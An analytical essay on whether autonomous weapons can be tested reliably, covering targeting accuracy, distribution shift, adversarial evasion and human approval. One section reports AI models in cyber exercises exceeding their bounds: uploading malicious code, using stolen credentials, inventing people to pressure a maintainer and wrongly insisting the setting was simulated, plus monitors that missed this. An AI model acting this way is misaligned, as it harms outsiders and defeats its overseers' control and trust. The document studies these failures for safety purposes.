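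Plenty of evidence shows that people make terrible mistakes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) reports that international forces in Afghanistan and the coalition against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria carried out legal and policy reviews of every strike, yet the strikes still harmed significant numbers of civilians. Mistakes seem especially likely when forces choose targets at short notice, as they did in the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in 2015 and in most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen.

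This evidence supports Arkin's claim that human performance is far from perfect, but it doesn't provide a benchmark. Nobody has counted how many protected people the same forces met and spared, so the figures can't be used to calculate a rate of wrongful attacks. They also include civilians who died near a lawful target, and they mostly concern air strikes, which differ greatly from house searches by soldiers.

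An army could try to measure how often soldiers shoot protected people by sending soldiers and robots through the same staged scenes. If the soldiers shot 1 in 100, about 300 independent trials in which the robot made no mistake would suggest that it was better. If they shot 1 in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 trials. The comparison might be unfair to the robot, because soldiers in an exercise know that nobody will kill them and probably make fewer mistakes than they would in battle.

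While the radio link works, the right human benchmark for the machine is a remote operator, because that is often the alternative. A remote operator has more time and less to fear than a frightened recruit at the door, who would be the easiest human to outperform.

An average can also hide which civilians are most at risk. A wrongful attack rate of 2 per cent could mean that the robot makes occasional mistakes with everyone, or that it attacks every farmer with a hoe and no other civilians. Soldiers have blind spots too, but these differ from one soldier to the next, and one soldier may stop another from firing. A thousand robots with the same onboard model are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

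A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer deaths. If robots made half as many mistakes per encounter but an army used them for three times as many encounters, wrongful attacks would rise by half. Such heavier use seems a real possibility, since protecting soldiers is one of the main reasons to buy the robots.

Arkin's argument is probably strongest for deliberate crimes, since a robot won't kill prisoners in revenge for a friend's death. But if a commander loads a target profile that matches every man in the village, the robot will follow it. Even outperforming the average soldier doesn't by itself make a robot's use lawful, because the commander must still take whatever further precautions are feasible.

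### What a 90 per cent accuracy figure left out

A reported check of Lavender, an Israeli military system, shows how much can be missing from a test result. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) classes Lavender as decision support, not an autonomous weapon, but testing it raises the same statistical questions.

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which someone can become a target. Drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

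According to a passage of Abraham's article that iSideWith reposted, intelligence personnel checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found the system 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved it for wide use, about two weeks into the war. Ynetnews also reported the check and the 90 per cent figure.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and says it isn't a list of operatives whom forces may attack. It also says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use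 of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

If the reported figures are right, the main problem was the error rate rather than the sample size. With 270 correct answers for 300 people, for example, the true accuracy would probably lie between about 87 and 93 per cent. But a 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people wrongly classified.

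The 90 per cent describes the people the system selected, so it corresponds to the last row of the earlier table, not to the wrongful attack rate. Wrongly marking 3,700 of Gaza's roughly two million inhabitants would be an error rate of less than 2 in 1,000, which would look excellent in a test report. Both figures could be accurate, but neither measures how many militants the system missed.

The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its armed wing, and someone who works for its civil administration is not a lawful target for that reason alone. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the system, they could easily have repeated its mistakes. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender, or a tool with the same technology, was trained on data about a few labelled suspects and a much larger population whose status nobody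 had confirmed. Possible grounds for suspicion included belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones.

An accuracy figure also applies only to the score threshold at which it was measured. If officers lower the threshold to get more targets, they should expect a larger share of those targets to be wrong, and the old sample no longer represents the list.

Finally, the check covered the names on a list, not the people harmed in the attacks. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked these people at home at night, with their families present, so a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill his children. Someone else might also have been carrying his phone, and Human Rights Watch considers phones a poor way to establish where a person is. A test of the village robot would have to record every person its shots hit, whether or not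 it had aimed at them.

### What mathematical proof can cover

Tests only sample what a machine might do, while formal verification proves that a program obeys a written rule for every input the proof covers. A proof that the robot never attacks a civilian would remove the need to stage thousands of surrenders in tests.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that these methods are hard to apply to AI systems, so evaluators rely mainly on simulations and operational tests, which give only a partial picture. This is true of the onboard model, but other parts of the robot are much simpler.

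A firing boundary is a good example. Engineers could put a small program between the model and the trigger and prove that it always obeys this rule:

fire only if the aim point is inside the boundary, the time is before the stop time, and nobody has withdrawn permission

The proof would hold whatever the model did. If the model gave a rifle score of 0.99 to a cow standing outside the boundary, the small program would still block the shot.

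The proof concerns the coordinates the program receives, which could be wrong. If jamming can shift the robot's estimated position by 30 metres, engineers have to draw the boundary at least 30 metres further in. They also have to make sure no other circuit can fire the gun. And a bullet that misses can cross the boundary, so a rule about aim points doesn't keep everyone outside it safe. These are ordinary engineering problems, though, and engineers can state each of them precisely.

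Writing a rule about civilians is much harder. The program receives numbers from sensors, so the rule would have to specify which combinations of numbers indicate a civilian. Additional Protocol I defines civilians mainly as people who don't belong to certain armed forces or groups, and sensors don't record membership.

Better proof methods wouldn't remove this difficulty. Suppose the caller in the village and a frightened relative produce exactly the same sensor readings. A program that responds only to those readings must treat them alike. Engineers could prove that the robot spares both, but it would then also spare every fighter who produces those readings.

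Researchers can sometimes prove a related property instead, for example that no small change in the brightness of a particular image would change the model's label. If the label was wrong to begin with, the proof shows only that the model will keep making the same mistake. A proof could also guarantee that the robot never fires at anyone whose rifle score is below 0.8, but the model could still give the farmer's hoe a higher score in the evening light, and the robot could then fire at him.

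## Why might a machine that passes its tests fail in the field?

A test measures how a robot performs in conditions the testers chose. A commander later uses the robot somewhere else, often with newer software, against an enemy who wants it to fail.

### When conditions change

The onboard model learned to recognize rifles from training examples, not from a written definition, and its output for a picture unlike any of those examples may be close to arbitrary.

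A robot can perform worse in the field than in its test even if it meets only conditions that the test included, because the harder conditions may be more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of a test's encounters with protected people take place in clear weather, where the robot wrongly attacks 0.1 per cent of them, and 10 per cent take place in fog, where it wrongly attacks 3 per cent. The overall rate in the test is 0.39 per cent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3). In a week of constant fog, the same robot would attack 3 per cent of the protected people it met, nearly eight times the test's overall rate.

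A careful tester can at least report results in fog separately. Other changes may be missing from the test entirely. The enemy may issue new winter jackets, or farmers may start wearing army-surplus ones. Shelling may cover a medic's red cross with dust. In some places men fire rifles into the air at weddings, and a robot trained elsewhere would detect a group of armed men shooting.

A small change in the input can be enough to make a program fail, as a US Air Force experiment from 2021 shows. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of it. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead,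 the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence figure was 90 per cent.

The trial tested an early program, and computer vision has improved greatly since. The false confidence is still the more worrying part of the result, as Simpson said. If the village robot's rifle scores stay high on unfamiliar pictures, requiring a score of 0.8 won't stop it from firing.

Simpson blamed the training data. According to the article, armies struggle to get good data because nobody can film Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, the way a car company can film pedestrians. Footage of soldiers surrendering at close range is probably even scarcer.

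Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding and ranking targets, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures don't separate missed targets from harmless objects that the system marked as targets, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of wrongful attacks.

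In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* gives a detection time of 2.2 seconds for Russian hardware. Both may well be right, since software can detect some vehicles very quickly and still miss others.

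Software that plans attacks can also fail to account for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a trial in which some AI-generated plans used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Even if the software recognised every target correctly, it may have chosen a weapon that couldn't find the target through cloud.

A robot may also rely on outdated information about a place. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The site had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Sources who had heard preliminary findings told CNN that the American military had based the target coordinates on intelligence that predated the school. Former officials blamed people rather than AI. Even with excellent cameras, an autonomous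 robot could make the same kind of error if it relied on a stored map of protected buildings and villagers had since moved their school into a barn.

The ICRC holds that commanders must account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike. A commander can foresee fog and, with some local knowledge, a wedding. But the commander would also need to know what the robot does in each case, and testers can't tell them how it behaves in a situation they never tested.

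### Accidental cues

A much-repeated story, probably a legend, tells of an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network performed perfectly in the laboratory but failed outside it. It had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones. The story's details change from one telling to the next, and nobody has produced a record of the experiment.

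Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the label, including features unrelated to the object. In 2018, for example, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that the networks often did worse on images from other hospitals. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital could raise a network's score without any information about the patient's lungs.

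A mock village could easily produce such a cue. The actors playing fighters might all wear new boots, or the crew might film the farmers in the morning and the riflemen in the afternoon. A model could then score well by detecting new boots or long shadows, but in a real village it could mistake a farmer for a fighter in the evening, when his shadow is long. Even a huge test in the mock village would miss this error, because more footage from there would contain the same coincidence.

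Testers who suspect that a network relies on a certain cue can change that cue and keep everything else the same. For example, they can film the same farmer with the same hoe in morning and evening light and see whether the rifle score changes. This is a strong test of any cue that somebody has thought of, but a network can also use patterns that no person would notice. Only tests at new sites, with new actors and cameras, are likely to expose those.

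### The enemy adapts

Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for the robot's weaknesses. A mistake that the robot makes once in 10,000 ordinary encounters hardly affects its test result, but an enemy who learns what causes the mistake may trigger it every day.

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an American example. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had trained a system to detect people, using several days of data from Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. They moved or looked different from the people in the training data, in ways a human guard would have noticed at once. The exercise was informal and the system was old, and retraining could probably have fixed those particular gaps, but the Marines needed no technical knowledge to find them.

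An enemy can also learn how to fool the robots by studying captured ones. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia AI computer in the drone's wreckage, with its object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable. Encryption would make the software harder to read, but an enemy who captured a working robot could still test what fools it. Since every robot in the fleet may carry the same model, a trick that works on one would probably work on all.

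#### Disguise and the danger to civilians

Most evasion harms the army that owns the robot, because the robot misses fighters. Disguise as civilians can also endanger real civilians, because it makes them harder to tell from fighters. If soldiers learn that the robot spares anyone who looks like a farmer, they have a reason to dress as farmers. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids soldiers to kill, injure or capture an enemy by pretending to be civilians, but some will do it anyway.

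The robot's owners must then either keep sparing everyone who looks like a farmer and accept that some will attack, or loosen the target profile, for example by lowering the required rifle score from 0.8 to 0.7. If they lower it, the invented farmer, who scored 0.74, becomes a target because of what someone else did in another village.

Enemies have long disguised themselves to fool human soldiers, and frightened soldiers also become quicker to shoot. But a soldier at a checkpoint can ask questions and may notice that a man dressed as a farmer is holding his hoe upside down. A change to the robots' target profile would take effect in every village at once.

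An enemy might want the robot to kill civilians, since the deaths would discredit the army that sent it. A test that measures only how well the robot finds hidden fighters would miss this danger.

### Models that misjudge whether a situation is real

The detector that gives the farmer a rifle score computes it from an image and has no representation of whether it is in an exercise, but general-purpose language models can reason about whether they are in one. Systems such as Scout AI's Fury already use large models to plan missions, so it matters whether these models behave the same way in tests and in real operations.

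The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

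In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as real during the incident. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but the earlier steps of the task had biased how it read the later ones.

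The researchers also edited the record and let the model continue from there. Just before committing to the upload, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, rising to 88 per cent when the record contained stronger signs of a real network. But it continued the attack about as often as before. It stopped using the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22 per cent of replays.

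#### The British replay

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. It had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

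In October the institute published a replay of the incident with simulated responses. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model used as its memory of the task. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

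They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file.

Both organisations tested other models in simulated versions of these situations.

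| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns measure different things, since Anthropic's also includes acts such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, a buyer's opinion of Opus 5 would depend heavily on which column they saw.

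Järviniemi and colleagues also can't tell whether the low figures for the newest models mean that they are safer or just better at recognising the test. Those models wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, that is, of whether they keep to intended limits, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic had the opposite difficulty interpreting its replications, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

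#### What this means for weapons

These were cybersecurity agents running without their usual safeguards, and none controlled a weapon. Järviniemi and colleagues say they offer no evidence about other kinds of task. The 60 and 82 per cent figures are not estimates for robots, and the results provide no evidence about a simple image detector.

There is reason to distrust certain tests of any weapon that relies on a general-purpose model. The model may take a mock village with actors and blank ammunition for an exercise. It could then behave more carefully than it would in battle, or less carefully because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Its answer when asked whether it may shoot a surrendering man would be weak evidence of what it would do an hour into a mission, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and attacked anyway.

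A model may also become less likely to follow an instruction as it takes more steps after reading it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems were in bounds, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had come three steps earlier. A commander's order to spare people in a barn would therefore be safer in a small separate program that can stop the weapon from firing than in the model's instructions.

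Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but less reassuring for a machine ordered to attack.

One recent experiment comes closer to targeting. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the American company Vals AI found that leading AI systems marked civilians, medical staff and ambulances as strike targets. Vals AI compared how 14 systems marked an AI-generated image when it was described as a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and when it was described as coming from a computer game. Weapon testers should make the same comparison, because so much testing uses simulations. Barkley and colleagues, for instance, took their drone images from a video game.

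### Updates and interacting machines

An army that learns the enemy has new jackets will want to retrain the model to recognize them. But the model uses largely the same parameters to score jackets, rifles and hoes, so retraining can also change how it scores hoes. A thousand faultless trials of the old version are therefore only indirect evidence about the retrained one.

A newer version can be worse in some respects. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity task, the rate of severely harmful actions was 22 per cent for Opus 4.7, 39 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 82 per cent for the more capable Mythos 5, then fell in later models. These are separate models rather than small updates to one, but Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the problem in Mythos 5.

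Improving one component can also make the whole system worse. In the small experiment by Barkley and colleagues, more accurate descriptions led one model to choose worse targets. A team that had tested only the descriptions would have expected the model's choices to improve.

Groups of robots create problems that no test of a single robot can reveal. Suppose ten robots pass a farmer carrying a hoe, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly marking him as a target. They share a target list, and one mark is enough for an attack. If their errors were independent, his risk would be about 1 in 100 (1 − 0.999^10). Requiring two robots to agree may add very little protection. Any given pair would both mark him only once in a million cases if their errors were independent, but robots with the same model are likely to make the same mistake about the hoe.

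One robot's actions can also change the situation another robot faces. For example, one robot fires at a rifleman, and a child runs from the noise towards a second robot, whose profile treats fast movement towards it as a threat. Both robots may have passed every test alone. An army can test its own robots together, but it can't test them with the enemy's, whose software it has never seen. The ICRC lists swarm technology among the developments that could erode existing legal limits.

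### What testers can do about it

Defenders of these weapons can reply that these problems are not unique to machines. Soldiers trained in a desert also make mistakes in a forest, and engineers can make such failures less likely.

The most obvious remedy is to test in many places and report the worst conditions separately. Real footage also helps. Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). That footage should cover a lot of weather and camouflage, but it comes from one war and was filmed from drones, whereas the village robot looks at people from the ground. Human Rights Watch warns, in its briefing on military decision-support systems, that data from one conflict may be a poor basis for testing in another.

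Repeated exercises can reveal faults that tests on recorded footage miss. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers and testers took part with the soldiers, so they could correct problems between exercises. However, firing at practice targets can't test whether a machine recognizes surrender, and exercises involving people have to use actors.

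Hostile testing deals more directly with an enemy who adapts. The army gives a team a copy of the robot and several weeks to fool it, for example by making it attack people it should spare. The DARPA exercise suggests that some of the team should be ordinary soldiers rather than engineers. After its incidents, Anthropic added to its standard tests some tasks that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. It acknowledges that it had never tried that combination before and that other gaps probably remain. A hostile team can only try what its members think of, and the enemy has more people and more time.

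Monitoring during use can catch some of what the tests missed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the cyber incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But its monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A monitor on a weapon should therefore check the scene with its own sensors rather than rely on the model's description of it.

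A monitor on the robot could make it hold fire when the camera images differ too much from the training data. This would be a better safeguard than the confidence score that misled the Air Force, but it would make the robot least useful in unfamiliar places, and an enemy might learn to trigger it. Remote supervision fails when the radio link fails. Reviewing a recording the next day may protect people in the next village, but not civilians the robot has already shot.

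Retesting after every update would restore some of the lost evidence. Engineers can rerun thousands of simulated cases overnight, but developers who see the same cases repeatedly will gradually tune the model to pass them. Staging thousands of surrenders with new actors would take far longer. If the enemy changes its clothing or tactics every few weeks, the commander may have to choose between a tested model that is outdated and a newer one that nobody has tested properly.

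## Would narrower orders or human approval solve the problem?

If an army can't test its robot for every situation, it could reduce the number of situations the robot has to judge. Sari's article for the Lieber Institute describes three options for when an activated weapon has found a possible target. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make the legal judgement using its software, or break off if it can't make that judgement. The commander can also narrow the order before activation by limiting where the robot may fire, at what and for how long.

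Leaving the legal judgement to software is the hardest of these options to verify. Suppose one of the village riflemen is standing three metres from the child. Software might estimate the chance that a bullet would hit the child, but judging proportionality also requires estimating the military advantage of killing the rifleman, which depends on the rest of the battle. Killing him matters more if he is covering a bridge the army needs tonight than if the army has already crossed somewhere else. Sari says it is widely agreed that current systems can't make such judgements. A large language model could produce a reasoned answer, but testers would struggle to score it because experienced officers would disagree about which answer was right.

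The technically easiest option is to have the robot break off in hard cases. Engineers could, for example, forbid it to fire whenever an unidentified person is within ten metres of the line of fire. But Sari points out that the robot would also have to break off if it expected to damage civilian property, since that too requires a proportionality judgement. In a village, almost everything behind a rifleman is civilian housing. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the robot from shooting at a man in a window if the bullets might also damage the house next door, which is still civilian property even though the house he is firing from may have become a military objective.

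### Asking a person first

The best reason for requiring human approval is that an operator who looks at the robot's picture may recognise a hoe that the robot has misidentified as a weapon. Sari objects that returning control to a person slows the attack and is "operationally self-defeating". That seems too strong for a ground robot, which can often wait, although some riflemen would escape during the delay.

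Approval also requires a radio link that can carry pictures, because an operator who receives only the words "rifleman, 0.81" cannot check whether the target is a rifleman. Jamming often brings down drones in Ukraine before they reach their targets, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025).

Some weapons already operate without a link to a human operator. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted Russian V2U drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, so nobody could have approved their attacks in flight. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, and that it continues to do so despite civilian casualties. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a Ukrainian developer's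 claim that drones in a test had full authority to select and kill targets. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

If the village robot may fire only with approval, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. A fibre-optic cable, which some drones in Ukraine trail behind them, can't be jammed, but it could snag or break inside a house. The army could instead let an approval stay valid after the link fails. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a rifleman, the link fails, and the rifleman goes around a corner with the robot after him. By then he may have dropped his rifle, or the robot may be following somebody else. An approval that expired after five seconds would be safer, but it would often run out before the robot had a clear shot.

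#### Do people check, or just agree?

Even with a perfect link, approval protects the farmer only if the operator is willing to overrule the machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with two simulations of drone warfare in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

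| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, even though it had told them it could make mistakes. More encouragingly, people who had first answered "civilian" were less likely to change their minds than people who had answered "enemy".

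The experiment tested memory. Nothing in the returning image showed which symbol it had carried, so participants couldn't check their answer by looking again. An operator who doubts the robot's label for the farmer, however, can look for a blade at the end of the handle. The participants were also a university sample and people recruited online, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures.

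In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave people a task whose answer they could check for themselves. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

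In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. These rates are far lower than in the drone simulations. They suggest that clear evidence and training both help, though the experiment can't show that training caused the difference between cadets and the public.

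Both groups in the experiment also "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates how often people ignored good advice. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count must include many cases in which someone's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. People do sometimes overrule a machine that is right, though. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

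Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing was good, but a misleading test report could also weaken the human check meant to catch the robot's mistakes. A more accurate robot may weaken that check too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

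The experiment couldn't measure what people overlook when the machine doesn't alert them. In the village, the robot might correctly mark a rifleman and fail to mark the child behind him. An operator who is asked only "Is this a rifleman?" could answer correctly and still approve a shot that hits the child.

Soldiers may be more sceptical when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military decisions, participants often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who doubts a program's moral judgement may still trust it to recognise a rifle.

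An army could reduce the problem by hiding the robot's score until the operator has answered. That isn't enough, because participants in both experiments answered first and then changed their minds. The operator's first answer would have to be final, and the robot would fire only if it and the operator had separately identified a fighter. This would still fail when both made the same mistake, as they might if the hoe looked like a rifle in the picture.

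### Holding fire when unsure

A robot without a radio link can still hold its fire in doubtful cases. In the invented place with 950 civilians and 50 fighters, the robot attacked 95 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians. If the army raised the required score, the robot might attack only 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of the civilians.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Stricter threshold, with an operator for doubtful cases |
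|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians attacked | 19 | About 1 | About 3 |
| Fighters attacked | 47.5 | 30 | About 46 |
| Fighters not attacked | 2.5 | 20 | About 4 |
| Civilian share of those attacked | 29% | 3% | 6% |

The stricter threshold spares 18 civilians, a large improvement, but it leaves 20 of the 50 fighters in place. If the robot reports the area as clear, the infantry who follow will walk into them. It could accurately and usefully report "not attacked, status unknown" for each person it passes over, but then it would be scouting the area, and someone else would have to clear it.

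Sending the robot around again would also put more civilians at risk. If its errors on each pass were independent, five passes would raise the number of civilians attacked from about one to nearly five (950 × (1 − 0.999^5)). The fighters it missed the first time might be no easier to identify on the fifth pass.

The last column of the table combines the stricter threshold with human approval. The robot attacks alone only above the stricter threshold, and it refers everyone who falls between the two thresholds to an operator. That group is about 18 civilians and 17.5 fighters, so each person referred is about equally likely to be either. An operator who is right nine times out of ten would approve attacks on about 16 of the fighters and two of the civilians. An operator who accepts every suggestion would bring the total back to 19 dead civilians.

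At 20 seconds each, these 36 cases would take 12 minutes, which is not much for a mission of this size. The load would be much heavier if ten robots referred cases to the same operator. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) studies how a machine should choose which cases to refer when the operator's accuracy depends on workload. In its first experiment, people classified objects on a simulated radar display at different workloads, and 18 of the 28 participants completed enough of the task for their results to be usable. A busy operator may skip steps or fail to reach every object, so referring more cases doesn't necessarily make better use of the operator.

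The figures also depend on the army having tested its robot enough to know these error rates, and on the enemy not learning to look like the fighters the robot spares.

### Limits on place, time and target

Orders can also keep the robot away from hard cases. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians. A tank is a military objective even when parked, whereas a civilian car that soldiers have requisitioned is one only while they are using it. A weapon set to attack the kind of utility truck enemy soldiers drive may also hit one full of fleeing families.

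The two limits work together. Barkley and colleagues tested a detector that marked excavators as tanks. That error could kill a builder near a town, but it would hardly matter on a stretch of desert with no excavators. The commander needs only good evidence that the area contains no excavators, not software that can tell every tank from every excavator. A drone crew can often gather that evidence before activation, and a lawyer can check it.

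Time limits help because the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a civilian crosses the area once every five hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one will appear is about 3 per cent during a ten-minute mission (1 − e^(−1/30)) and about 63 per cent during a five-hour one. A larger area or a busier road would raise both figures. The ICRC would also limit the number of strikes in one operation, since each strike is another chance for something to go wrong.

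Keeping a mission short does much less to protect wounded or surrendering soldiers than to protect civilians. Civilians may wander in at any time, so a short mission leaves less time for that to happen, but the attack itself causes the wounds and often the surrenders. If a robot fights for ten minutes, several soldiers could be wounded or surrender in the first two minutes, and the robot would then have to spare them.

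Clearing an inhabited village breaks all of these limits. The targets are people, civilians are present, and the job lasts until nobody is left to fight. If the commander sets a ten-minute limit, the robot may stop when it has searched only one of the three houses. Restricting it to the trench may protect the farmer and the child, but the houses stay uncleared, and the medic and the wounded man may well be in the trench.

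An army could try to create the right conditions by warning civilians to leave. But some would stay because they were old, ill or afraid of the road, like the 77-year-old woman whom Ukrainian operators collected from Lyman, so the commander couldn't treat everyone who remained as an enemy. The robot could still be useful under a narrower order. It might attack armoured vehicles on the empty ground outside the village, then enter the houses with its gun locked and send pictures to soldiers, who would decide what to do about the people inside.

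### How one changed condition alters the answer

Fighting over empty trenches and bunkers in the mountains, with no village nearby, looks like the best case for a robot that attacks people. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes fictional battles for governments to use in thinking about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It lists conditions that users can change in each battle, but leaves the legal conclusions to them.

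In one scenario, a brigade has to break through 500 metres of a fortified line in the mountains. A reinforced battalion holds the trenches and bunkers, and the nearest settlement is hours away. Fog hides the attackers but degrades their sensors. The commander wants to move before daylight removes the cover and the defenders strengthen their position.

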